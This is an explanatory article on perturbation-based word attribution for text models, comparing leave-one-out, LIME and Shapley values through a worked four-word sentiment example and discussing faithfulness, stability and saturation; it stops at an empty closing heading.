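# Perturbation-based word attribution for text models: averaging, single-context scores and search

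## Word attribution, perturbed inputs, faithfulness and stability

Word attribution is a way of explaining a text model's output for a particular text. It gives each word a score or rank that should show how much the word contributed to the output. The usual teaching example is a sentiment classifier, which takes a text, often a line from a film review, and returns the probability that its tone is positive. Suppose it returns 0.95 for "the superb moving film". An attribution might give "superb" a high score, "moving" a somewhat lower one, and "the" and "film" scores near zero.

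In *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe an attribution method as one that takes a text $x$ with words $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and a model output $f(x)$, and assigns each word a relevance score $R(x_i)$. The output can be the probability of a class, as here, or of a language model's next word. Either way, the explanation is local, meaning that it applies only to one output on one text.

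Perturbation-based methods get their scores by changing words in the text, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. If removing "superb" lowers the output probability from 0.95 to 0.85, the drop of 0.10 is evidence of what the word contributed.

This procedure needs only the model's outputs. Gradient-based methods calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each word inside the model, so they require access to those numbers and a differentiable model. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, call methods that don't need this access model-agnostic. The same code can run on a neural network, a decision tree or a model available only through a paid interface. However, it takes more computation with each altered text, because each one requires another run of the model.

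Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identified 26 explanation methods based on removing features, many of them for images or tables of data. They showed that three choices define each method: how it removes a feature (in a text, a word), which model behaviour it tracks, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The choices are independent, so any way of removing words can be combined with any way of summarising their influence.

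### A four-word example

An invented classifier illustrates the definitions. For the text "the superb moving film" and its fragments, the probability of "positive" is 0.95 when "superb" and "moving" are both present, 0.90 with "superb" but not "moving", 0.85 with "moving" but not "superb", and 0.50 with neither. The one exception is the fragment "the moving", which gets 0.15 instead of 0.85.

Four words allow 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 selections, from the empty text to the full one. The table gives the output for all of them. Each row lists the outputs for one selection of the other three words, without "moving" and with it.

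| Other words present | Output without "moving" | Output with "moving" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| film | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| the, film | 0.50 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| superb | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| the, superb | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| superb, film | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| the, superb, film | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |

The left-hand column lists the partial contexts of "moving". A partial context is the set of other words still present when one measures a word's effect. The right-hand column holds the word's marginal contributions, a marginal contribution being the change in the output when one adds the word to a given partial context. For a word $i$ and a partial context $S$,

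$$\Delta_i(S) = f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S).$$

"Moving" adds only 0.05 wherever "superb" is present, because "superb" has already produced most of the increase. Without "superb" it adds 0.35, except when "the" is the only other word, where it subtracts 0.35. This exception also affects the contributions of words that otherwise add nothing. Adding "film" to "the moving" raises the output by 0.70, from 0.15 to 0.85, though "film" adds zero in each of its other seven partial contexts.

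This kind of oddity is plausible. Zhao and colleagues note that models can keep making confident predictions after word deletions reduce the input to nonsense, and they cite a question-answering model that became more confident as its question was shortened.

Such a table is too long to print for a text of ordinary length. In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) ran their experiments on film-review sentences that average 19 words, and 19 words allow 524,288 selections. Every practical method therefore uses only a small part of the table and has to summarize the entries in it.

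### What takes the place of a removed word

The table assumes that a removed word simply disappears, which is only one of the possibilities. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that calling a word important makes sense only by comparison with a counterfactual text, one in which something uninformative stands where the word stood. The replacement rule settles what that something is. They compare five rules:

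- Deletion. The word goes, the remaining words close up, and the text gets shorter.
- A mask token. A placeholder symbol takes the word's position. Models such as BERT, a widely used language model, meet this symbol in their initial training as a blank to fill in.
- A zero vector. The text keeps its length, but zeros replace the numbers that represent the word inside the model.
- A blocked attention position. The word stays where it is, but a setting in the model's attention mechanism, through which the representation of one word draws on the others, shuts it out.
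- A sampled word. Other words that would be likely in that position take its place, and one averages the model's output over them according to how likely each is.

These rules produce quite different inputs when they remove "superb" from the invented text. Deletion leaves "the moving film", which is a natural phrase. Sampling might produce "the very moving film" or "the slow moving film", and the latter is unlikely to be praise.

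Kim and colleagues tested a sentiment classifier that returned 0.979 for "It's also, clearly, great fun". Replacing the second comma with a padding token, a meaningless filler, lowered the output to 0.890, so the comma would get credit for almost nine percentage points. Replacing it with the word "a" gave 0.977. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to the padded input being out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Neural networks tend to return lower probabilities on such inputs, whatever the missing word contributed. The remedy is to average the outputs over possible fillers, weighted by how likely each one is. The filler "not" lowers the output to 0.457, but it is unlikely in that position and so carries little weight. Hase and colleagues found that blocking attention positions and using mask tokens disturb models least. Zhou and Shah still use plain deletion because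 it is the popular choice, and the four-word example does the same.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Different methods and replacement rules can give different attributions for the same output, so we need a standard for judging them. For most purposes, whether the highlighted words look right is the wrong standard. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They give the worrying example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge relies on a false account of how the model made its prediction, and the defendant bears the legal consequences.

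Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, a rule that many evaluations break. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Tests should not rely on correct answers supplied by people either, since an attribution should account for wrong predictions as well as right ones. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible and would do better at their task, even though every highlight was arbitrary.

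Measurements support the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness, though not on every dataset. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each label. On the film reviews, scores from the model's attention weights agreed better with the marked words (0.417, where 1 is perfect agreement) than did scores from LIME (0.280), a method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs on many altered texts. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's output more, by an average of 0.187 compared with 0.129 for attention. By these measures, the attention scores were more plausible but less faithful than LIME's. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LIME did better on both measures.

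Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, found that the methods that did best on plausibility were not the ones that did best on faithfulness. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, by Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), participants rated LIME's explanations of a detector's decisions as the most useful, but predicted those decisions less well after seeing the explanations.

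Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody can observe a model's reasoning and compare the explanation with it. Every test is a proxy that rests on assumptions. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, deletion tests assume that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently of one another. They do not endorse this assumption, and the four-word table shows why one might doubt it, because "moving" is worth 0.05 or 0.35 depending on "superb". They also expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to any method, so they would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and texts, than whether it is faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis that takes up the same distinction, still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

 

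According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, this is because the proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions from one task or model to the next.

### Run-to-run stability, edit stability and context sensitivity

A second standard for attributions is stability. Schoenegger and colleagues remark that the word has several meanings in the literature. Readers easily mistake evidence about one meaning for evidence about another.

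Run-to-run stability is how closely attributions for the same text and model agree across random seeds. It becomes an issue when a method picks its altered texts at random. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) attributes LIME's instability to this sampling. Each call draws fresh samples from the same distribution and fits a slightly different linear model to them, so it may return a different explanation. In an experiment in *S-LIME* (2021), LIME explained a single prediction of a random forest (a classifier that pools many decision trees) 100 times, and only three features appeared consistently, in varying order. Deleting each word once from the full text, without replacing it, involves no random draw, so it gives the same scores every time if the model is fixed.

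Edit stability is the agreement between a text's word attributions before and after a small edit that preserves its meaning and the model's prediction. The reason to require it comes from a principle that, according to Jacovi and Goldberg, underlies much of the literature. If a model treats two similar inputs alike, its reasoning about them should be similar, so faithful explanations of that reasoning should be similar too.

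Schoenegger and colleagues measure run-to-run stability and edit stability separately. They call them consistency and continuity, terms from the review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022). To measure consistency, they generate five explanations of one document and compute how well the scores agree. To measure continuity, they use a small language model to replace one randomly chosen token (a word or piece of a word), check that the detector's decision stays the same, and repeat this until they have five variants. They then compare the explanations on the parts of the document that the edit did not change.

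A method that samples randomly can give slightly different scores each time it runs, so a change in scores after an edit may come from the sampling rather than the edit. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) therefore first measures how much LIME's explanations vary as the number of samples ranges from 1,000 to 7,000 (the default is 5,000). It then looks for edits that preserve the meaning of the text but change the explanation by more than that baseline.

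Context sensitivity is how much a word's measured effect varies with the partial context. It is a property of the model for a given text and replacement rule, and it exists even without randomness or edits to the original text. In the table, the marginal contribution of "moving" ranges from −0.35 to 0.35, and that of "superb" from 0.10 to 0.80. Zhou and Shah illustrate a common cause with the sentence "This movie is great, superb and beautiful", where the other two adjectives still support the prediction if any one is deleted.

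A method can fully satisfy one of these properties and completely lack another. One that always ranked words from left to right would be perfectly stable from run to run, and also under edits that only swapped synonyms, but its rankings would contain no information about the model. The mean of all eight differences in the table is the same on every run, however much the differences vary. But if three of the eight rows were drawn at random, the mean would depend heavily on whether the −0.35 row was among them, so context sensitivity would make the result less stable from run to run.

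*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) studies another source of variation, the randomness in training the model. In that case the attributions may differ because the models differ, and a method that reported the difference would be working correctly.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most widely used tests of faithfulness come from DeYoung and colleagues. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output falls when one removes the words that an attribution ranks highest, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the output falls when one keeps only those words, and lower is better. A negative comprehensiveness means that removing the words raised the output, which would be strange if they were the reason for the original output.

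Both definitions leave open how many words to remove or keep. Zhou and Shah avoid the choice by averaging over every step. For a text of $L$ words, let $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$ be the text without its $l$ top-ranked words and $\hat{x}^{(l)}$ the text with only those $l$ words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left(f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\right)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left(f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\right)$$

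Here is the calculation for the ranking superb, moving, film, the:

| Step $l$ | Text after removal | Output | Fall | Text kept | Output | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the superb moving film | 0.95 | 0.00 | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | the moving film | 0.85 | 0.10 | superb | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 2 | the film | 0.50 | 0.45 | superb moving | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| 3 | the | 0.50 | 0.45 | superb moving film | 0.95 | 0.00 |
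| 4 | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.45 | the superb moving film | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The falls add up to 1.45 and the shortfalls to 0.50. Dividing each sum by five gives a comprehensiveness of 0.29 and a sufficiency of 0.10. If the ranking had put "moving" ahead of "superb", comprehensiveness would have been 0.28 and sufficiency 0.11, both slightly worse.

The absolute values need some care because the empty text contributes 0.09 to each average under any ranking, so nearly all of the 0.10 for sufficiency is unrelated to word order. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report scores for random rankings as a reference. On the film reviews, random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, compared with 0.187 for LIME.

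Moreover, only the order of the scores matters. An attribution that gives "superb" 0.9 and "moving" 0.8 does as well as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, provided the ranking of all the words is the same. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) treats this as a defect and proposes softer versions of the metrics, which blank out part of each word's internal representation in proportion to its score.

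A variant for long documents uses fixed proportions. DeYoung and colleagues, whose datasets range from 16 to 4,761 tokens per text on average, remove or keep the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and average the results, so that scores are comparable across lengths. Hase and colleagues use 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and round up the number of words kept. Under their rule, the ranking above would get a comprehensiveness of about 0.11 and a sufficiency of about 0.04, compared with 0.29 and 0.10 when averaging over all steps. Both pairs are valid, so scores from different papers are hard to compare without knowing which version each used. DeYoung and colleagues do not claim that their measures are the best, and they call how to measure faithfulness an open question.

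### One number for each word

The table holds eight marginal contributions for "moving", but an attribution gives the word only one number. Covert and colleagues show that existing methods arrive at this number in different ways. Some remove each feature on its own from the full input, which gives 0.05 for "moving". Others, such as those that compute Shapley values, a weighted average from game theory, also use the partial contexts without "superb", so the result depends on how much weight the rows with 0.35 and −0.35 receive. Still others search for a set of features that performs well together, and for a text this idea can be extended to searching for a whole ranking of words, with comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the target. The importance of a word can therefore mean its effect in the text where it stands, its typical effect across many versions of that text, or its place in the ranking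 that scores best.

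## Scoring a word in the one context where it occurs

The simplest way to get one number from the eight differences for "moving" is to take the last row of its table, where all the other words are present, and ignore the rest. This is leave-one-out, or occlusion. A word's score is the output for the full text $x$ minus the output for the text without that word:

$$\text{score}(i) = f(x) - f(x \setminus \{i\}).$$

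For the four-word example this takes five runs of the model, one on the full text, which returns 0.95, and one for each deletion.

| Word removed | Text that remains | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | the moving film | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| moving | the superb film | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| the | superb moving film | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| film | the superb moving | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Language processing papers usually cite *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) for this method. Earlier that year, *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* introduced an omission score, which measures how much a model's internal representation of a sentence changes when a word is removed, such as "black" from "the black dog is running". Li and colleagues instead measured the change in the model's prediction, so their word scores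 need only the model's outputs.

They worked with the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label, which is near zero when the model is confident and right and grows as the probability falls. A word's importance is the proportional increase in this quantity when the word is removed. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but their tables match this definition.) In the four-word example, removing "superb" raises the quantity from 0.051 to 0.163, an increase of 2.2 times the original value, and removing "moving" gives an increase of 1.1 times that value. Plain differences rank the words in the same order, but the sizes of these scores are harder to interpret because dividing by a number near zero produces very large scores. In the most accurate of their three networks, "masterpiece" scored 104.

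Li and colleagues used the scores to explain errors as well as correct predictions. A negative score means the model does better without the word. "Skip" scored −0.83 in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is praise, and "bonehead" scored −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Many of the worst cases had a recognisable cause, such as irony, a concession ("flat, but with...") or a sentiment word that described the plot rather than the film.

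### Why people use it

In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), from the software company Workday, consider organisations that route tickets or screen for risk with a model they can reach only through a paid interface. Leave-one-out needs no other access to the model. Unlike Li and colleagues, they score the label the model predicted, so they don't need to know the correct one.

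In that setting, the score is how much lower the model's confidence would have been without the word. An auditor can check it by deleting the word and running the model again, and a deterministic model will give the same result every time. Zhang and colleagues fix the decoding of their language models so that a change in the explanation must come from a change in the text.

A text of $L$ words needs $L+1$ runs. A 19-word sentence therefore needs 20 of the 524,288 possible selections, and the runs are independent, so they can be done in parallel. Zhang and colleagues still think this takes too much computation to explain every decision of a live system, though it is well suited to checks before deployment and to selective audits. A prompt of many thousands of tokens needs far more computation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, expect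 calculating leave-one-out scores directly to be intractable at that length, so they look for faster ways to estimate them. They see uses for the scores in crediting sources, pruning a prompt and detecting some poisoning attacks.

Another advantage of leave-one-out is that every altered text differs from the original by only one word. In the example, it never runs the model on "the moving", so that fragment's odd output of 0.15 can't affect any score.

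Deleting a single word can still make a sentence ungrammatical. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) gives the example of "It 's a masterpiece.", which deletion turns into "It 's a ." If a model treats ungrammatical text as negative, deleting almost any word from a positive sentence will produce a large drop, and deleting words from a negative sentence will produce almost none. The scores would then reflect how the model treats ungrammatical text rather than what the words mean. This is a serious problem for plain deletion, but one can replace the word with a better filler and still score it in a single context.

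### Saturation

The four scores in the example add up to 0.15, but the full text raises the output by 0.45, from 0.50 for the empty text to 0.95. The scores leave out two-thirds of this increase because "superb" and "moving" have much the same effect. When either is deleted, the other keeps the output at 0.85 or more, so neither deletion shows how much the two words contribute together.

This is called saturation. The text contains more evidence than the model needs, so removing any one piece changes little. Zhou and Shah's sentence with "great, superb and beautiful" is a typical example. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates the problem with a small network that has two inputs and whose output stops rising once they add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so both get a score of zero even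 though the output depends only on them.

Saturation also occurs outside toy networks. *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* (2019) describes it as widespread among image classifiers, because many visual features can support one decision at once. Removing features from a picture of a zebra hardly lowered the confidence of any of the classifiers. Long texts probably have the same problem, since Harbecke and Alt expect tasks with longer inputs not to be very sensitive to the loss of single words.

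Part of the shortfall comes from the scale of measurement. A probability can't go above 1, so a word added when the output is already 0.90 can raise it only slightly. *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) notes that one can take the difference either in probabilities or in the raw scores from which the model computes them. For a two-class model, the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, serve the same purpose. The log-odds are 2.94 for the full text and 0 for the empty text. Removing "superb" lowers them by 1.21, and removing "moving" lowers them by 0.75, so the scores now account for two-thirds of the total rather than one-third. Changing the scale doesn't help with the capped network, though, because its output doesn't change at all.

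Saturation also makes rankings fragile. Zhang and colleagues break ties by choosing the leftmost word, which sensibly keeps results repeatable. But in a text where every word scores zero, the first word would rank as the most important, even if it was "the". Exact ties are unusual in practice, so near-ties are a more realistic concern, because a trivial difference in output then decides the order.

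### The influence of neighbouring words

A related complaint is that the score doesn't separate a word's effect from the effects of the words around it. "Moving" scores 0.05 here but would have scored 0.35 in "the moving film", where it plays the same role. Someone who compared the two explanations might conclude that the model was no longer sensitive to "moving", when only the surrounding words had changed. Similarly, the negative score of "bonehead" reflects a failure to combine the word with "smartest", not the effect of "bonehead" alone.

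Li and colleagues averaged each word's score over all the test sentences that contain it. In their most accurate network, "greatest" averaged 9.5 and "love" only 1.7. These averages use complete sentences that people wrote, so they avoid odd fragments, but they describe how the model generally responds to a word and don't explain its output on one text.

### Why a low score may be correct

Defenders of leave-one-out can accept all of these observations and still hold that the score is accurate for the one context that occurred. Removing "moving" from "the superb moving film" changes the model's output by only 0.05. They can argue that a method that returned a larger number would be wrong about what happens when the word is missing from this text.

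The missing 0.30 can be defended in a similar way. Some attribution methods satisfy completeness, the condition that the scores add up to the output or to its change from a baseline. Harbecke and Alt reject this requirement for non-linear models, following earlier work which argued that it misrepresents how features interact. The example supports them. Splitting the 0.30 equally would give "superb" 0.25 and "moving" 0.20, which add up to 0.45 as completeness requires. But deleting "superb" lowers the output by 0.10, and 0.25 doesn't match the effect of any deletion from this text. Harbecke and Alt propose instead that a word's scores should sum to zero across the classes. Leave-one-out satisfies this, since removing "superb" lowers "positive" by 0.10 and raises "negative" by 0.10.

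Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, go further and treat low scores for redundant material as desirable. They argue that a passage should get credit only for information that the rest of the prompt doesn't supply. Otherwise, repeating an instruction would increase its apparent importance, and a reader might think several independent sources agreed. They compute scores from conditional mutual information, a statistical measure of shared information, rather than from a single deletion, but both copies of an exact duplicate still score zero.

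An example from Sengupta and colleagues conflicts with their own rule for duplicates. Person A gives directions to a café, B repeats them, C says something different, and the traveller follows A's directions. Sengupta and colleagues say the explanation should mainly credit A and give B almost nothing. But A and B make each other equally redundant, so the rule gives both of them zero, and nobody gets credit for the traveller's turn.

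The defence therefore holds for the question of what would change if one word were removed, which leave-one-out answers correctly. It doesn't extend to why the model returned 0.95 rather than 0.50, because that question concerns all the words together and the four scores total only 0.15. An editor who removed both adjectives because each had a low score would expect the output to fall by 0.15, but it would fall by 0.45.

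Text can also be redundant with what the model already knows. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) divides a prompt into units and measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when each one is removed. It sets negative scores to zero and converts the rest into shares of the total. It treats a unit with less than an equal share as something the model mostly knew already. This inference is reasonable if the units don't overlap. But if two passages state the same unfamiliar fact, removing only one may change the log-probability very little, and both could be classified as prior knowledge even though the model got the fact from the prompt.

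### Removing several words at once

The obvious fix is to delete words together. Deleting both "superb" and "moving" lowers the output by 0.45, which is 0.30 more than the sum of their separate scores. That difference measures how much each word makes up for the loss of the other when only one is deleted. Deleting pairs isn't always enough. In "great, superb and beautiful", any one of the adjectives can support the prediction without the other two, so all three have to be deleted.

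The number of runs grows quickly with the length of the text and the number of words deleted together. A 19-word sentence has 171 pairs and 969 triples. A review of 120 words, the average length of the hotel reviews that Li and colleagues studied, has 7,140 pairs and 280,840 triples. Deleting only unbroken phrases takes fewer runs (190 for a 19-word sentence, counting single words), but it misses redundant words that are far apart.

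In a different approach, Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted label. An exact answer would require trying every combination, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to decide which words to delete. Its reward was 1 divided by the number of deleted words if the label changed and 0 otherwise, with an adjustment that favoured deleting neighbouring words together. On the hotel reviews, it often picked out phrases about the aspect in question, such as the rooms or the service. For one of the two classifiers, however, it had to delete more words and sometimes deleted passages about other aspects.

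When this procedure succeeds, the label changes, so the result is a counterfactual. The set is not guaranteed to be the smallest one that changes the label. The second model also uses the classifier's internal representations and learns from random samples, so the method loses two of the main attractions of leave-one-out.

### Gradient scores are local in a different way

Gradient scores also describe one text with all its words in place, and they take much less compute than leave-one-out because they don't need a separate run for each word. But they measure the response to a tiny change, whereas leave-one-out removes the whole word. The two scores can differ greatly because the slope at one point may not predict the effect of a large change. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, warn that important parts of an input can have a gradient of zero.

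Suppose the capped network outputs the sum of its inputs up to a limit of 1, and the inputs are 1 and 0.5. The gradient is zero for both, since small changes leave the sum above the limit. Setting the first input to 0, however, lowers the output from 1 to 0.5. Multiplying each gradient by its input comes closer to leave-one-out, and *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order approximation to the effect of setting the input to zero. In this example, though, the product is also zero for both inputs.

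A further difficulty with text is that a slightly altered word vector usually doesn't correspond to any word. Harbecke and Alt object to gradients for this reason, and their measurements suggest that the difference matters. They compared several methods with their own version of occlusion, which replaces a word with likely alternatives. The average correlation between its scores and those from plain deletion was 0.60 on a test of logical entailment, 0.52 on sentiment and 0.25 on grammatical acceptability. For gradient times input, the average correlations were −0.03, 0.02 and 0.02. These results don't establish which method is more faithful, but they make it risky to use gradient times input as a faster substitute for removing words.

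## Averaging a word's effect over subsets of the text

Averaging methods use the rows of the table that leave-one-out does not use. They run the model on many fragments of the text and give each word its mean or fitted effect across them. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs, while the Shapley value is a weighted mean of a word's marginal contributions. A linear fit with suitable weights returns the Shapley values exactly.

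### How LIME works

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it on the assumption that a complicated model may behave roughly like a simple one close to a given input. A weighted sum of words can then describe the model there, even if it would be a poor description of the model everywhere else. For text, the method has four steps:

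1. Delete words at random. LIME picks a number between 1 and the number of distinct words in the text, picks that many words and deletes every occurrence of them. By default it makes 5,000 altered texts in this way.
2. Run the model on each altered text and record the probability of the class in question.
3. Weight each altered text by its closeness to the original, so that texts with few deletions count most.
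4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which words are present, and keep only a few words so that a person can read the result.

The fit minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(f(x_i)-\beta_0-\sum_{j}\beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2,$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 if word $j$ is present in altered text $x_i$ and 0 if it isn't, and $\pi_i$ is the weight of that text. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the word's score. To keep the explanation short, Ribeiro and colleagues first choose a fixed number of words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the chosen words by least squares.

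"Why Should I Trust You?" tested LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that its accuracy did not reveal.

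### What LIME's coefficients converge to

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out what a coefficient from such a fit measures in the default software, leaving aside the step that keeps only a few words. They proved that as the number of altered texts grows, the coefficients settle around fixed values that depend only on the model, the text and LIME's settings. The guarantee has little practical use because the number of altered texts it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with $e^{10/\nu^2}$, where $\nu$ is the width of the function that sets the weights (the kernel). At the default width of 0.25, that factor is $e^{160}$. In their experiments, however, 100 runs with the usual 5,000 altered texts matched the predicted values well.

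The fixed values are easiest to interpret when the kernel is very wide, so that all altered texts get about equal weight. For a long text, a word's coefficient is then roughly proportional to the model's average output when that word is present minus the typical average when other words are present.

Mardaoui and Garreau also checked models simple enough for the right answer to be clear. If a model only detects whether one word is present, that word gets a coefficient of 1 and all the others get 0. If a model detects either "food" or both "about" and "everything", those three words get large coefficients and the rest get values near zero. For a linear model, a word's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of the model's own coefficient and the word's TF-IDF value, which is high for words frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. LIME is also linear in the model, so its explanation of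 the sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. These results are reassuring, but they cover decision rules and linear models, not neural networks.

The kernel width is harder to defend. If LIME deletes $s$ of $d$ distinct words, the altered text gets the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\left(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\right)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

In one review, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so the choice of width would determine whether the word counted for or against the prediction. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

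The four-word text shows the problem too. At the default width, texts with one, two, three and four deletions get weights of 0.87, 0.50, 0.14 and 0.0003. With unlimited samples and no cap on the number of words, the fit gives "superb" 0.322, "film" 0.138, "moving" 0.132 and "the" −0.003. This ranks "film" above "moving", although deleting "film" from the full text changes nothing. A very wide kernel puts "moving" back in second place, with scores of 0.333 for "superb", 0.143 for "moving", 0.083 for "film" and −0.057 for "the".

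At the other extreme, suppose only the full text and the four single deletions counted. The linear model's five coefficients, including the intercept, would then match the five outputs exactly, and its scores would be the leave-one-out scores.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value doesn't require choosing a kernel width because it starts from a rule for sharing credit. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's profit among the members according to what each contributes (Covert and Lee, 2021, *Improving KernelSHAP*). Here the members are words, and the profit is the rise in the output from 0.50 for the empty text to 0.95 for the full text.

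Suppose we add the words to an empty text one at a time in random order, putting each in its original position. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when it arrives, taken over all possible orders. The weight of each partial context follows from this. A word is equally likely to arrive first, second or in any other place, so the probability that exactly $k$ words precede it is $1/d$ in a text of $d$ words. Every set of $k$ other words is then equally likely to be the one that came before. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the weight, and the Shapley value is

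$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{1}{d}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\Delta_i(S),$$

where the sum runs over all partial contexts $S$ and $\Delta_i(S)$ is the marginal contribution defined earlier. In a four-word text, the empty context and the context with all three other words each get a weight of 1/4, and the remaining six contexts get 1/12 each. For "moving", the calculation is as follows.

| Other words present | Weight | Marginal contribution | Product |
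|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | +0.35 | +0.0875 |
| the | 1/12 | −0.35 | −0.0292 |
| film | 1/12 | +0.35 | +0.0292 |
| superb | 1/12 | +0.05 | +0.0042 |
| the, film | 1/12 | +0.35 | +0.0292 |
| the, superb | 1/12 | +0.05 | +0.0042 |
| superb, film | 1/12 | +0.05 | +0.0042 |
| the, superb, film | 1/4 | +0.05 | +0.0125 |

The products add up to 0.142. The same calculation gives 0.308 for "superb", 0.058 for "film" and −0.058 for "the". The four values sum to 0.45, the whole rise in the output, because in any single order the changes must add up to the difference between the first output and the last.

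Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, the best-known use of Shapley values to explain models. They considered all methods that explain an output as a baseline plus one score per feature, and set three conditions:

- Local accuracy. This is completeness under another name: the baseline and the scores add up to the output.
- Missingness. A feature that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
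- Consistency. If the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every context, the feature's score must not fall.

Only the Shapley values satisfy all three, a result that Lundberg and Lee adapted from earlier work in game theory. The formula also gives zero to a word that never changes the output and equal scores to two words that contribute equally in every context, and it makes the values linear in the model, as LIME's are.

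The last column of the next table shows a simpler alternative, the Banzhaf value from game theory, which weights all eight partial contexts of a word equally.

| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME, default width | LIME, very wide | Shapley value | Uniform average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.100 | 0.322 | 0.333 | 0.308 | 0.338 |
| moving | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.113 |
| film | 0.000 | 0.138 | 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.088 |
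| the | 0.000 | −0.003 | −0.057 | −0.058 | −0.088 |
| Total before rounding | 0.150 | 0.588 | 0.503 | 0.450 | 0.450 |

The uniform averages also add up to 0.45 here, but only by coincidence. They don't in an idealised version of Zhou and Shah's sentence with "great", "superb" and "beautiful", where any one adjective is enough to raise the output from 0.50 to 0.95. Each adjective contributes 0.45 when added to the empty context and nothing when added to any other. The Shapley values are 0.15 each and add up to the full 0.45, while the uniform averages are 0.1125 each and add up to only three quarters of it.

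### Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP

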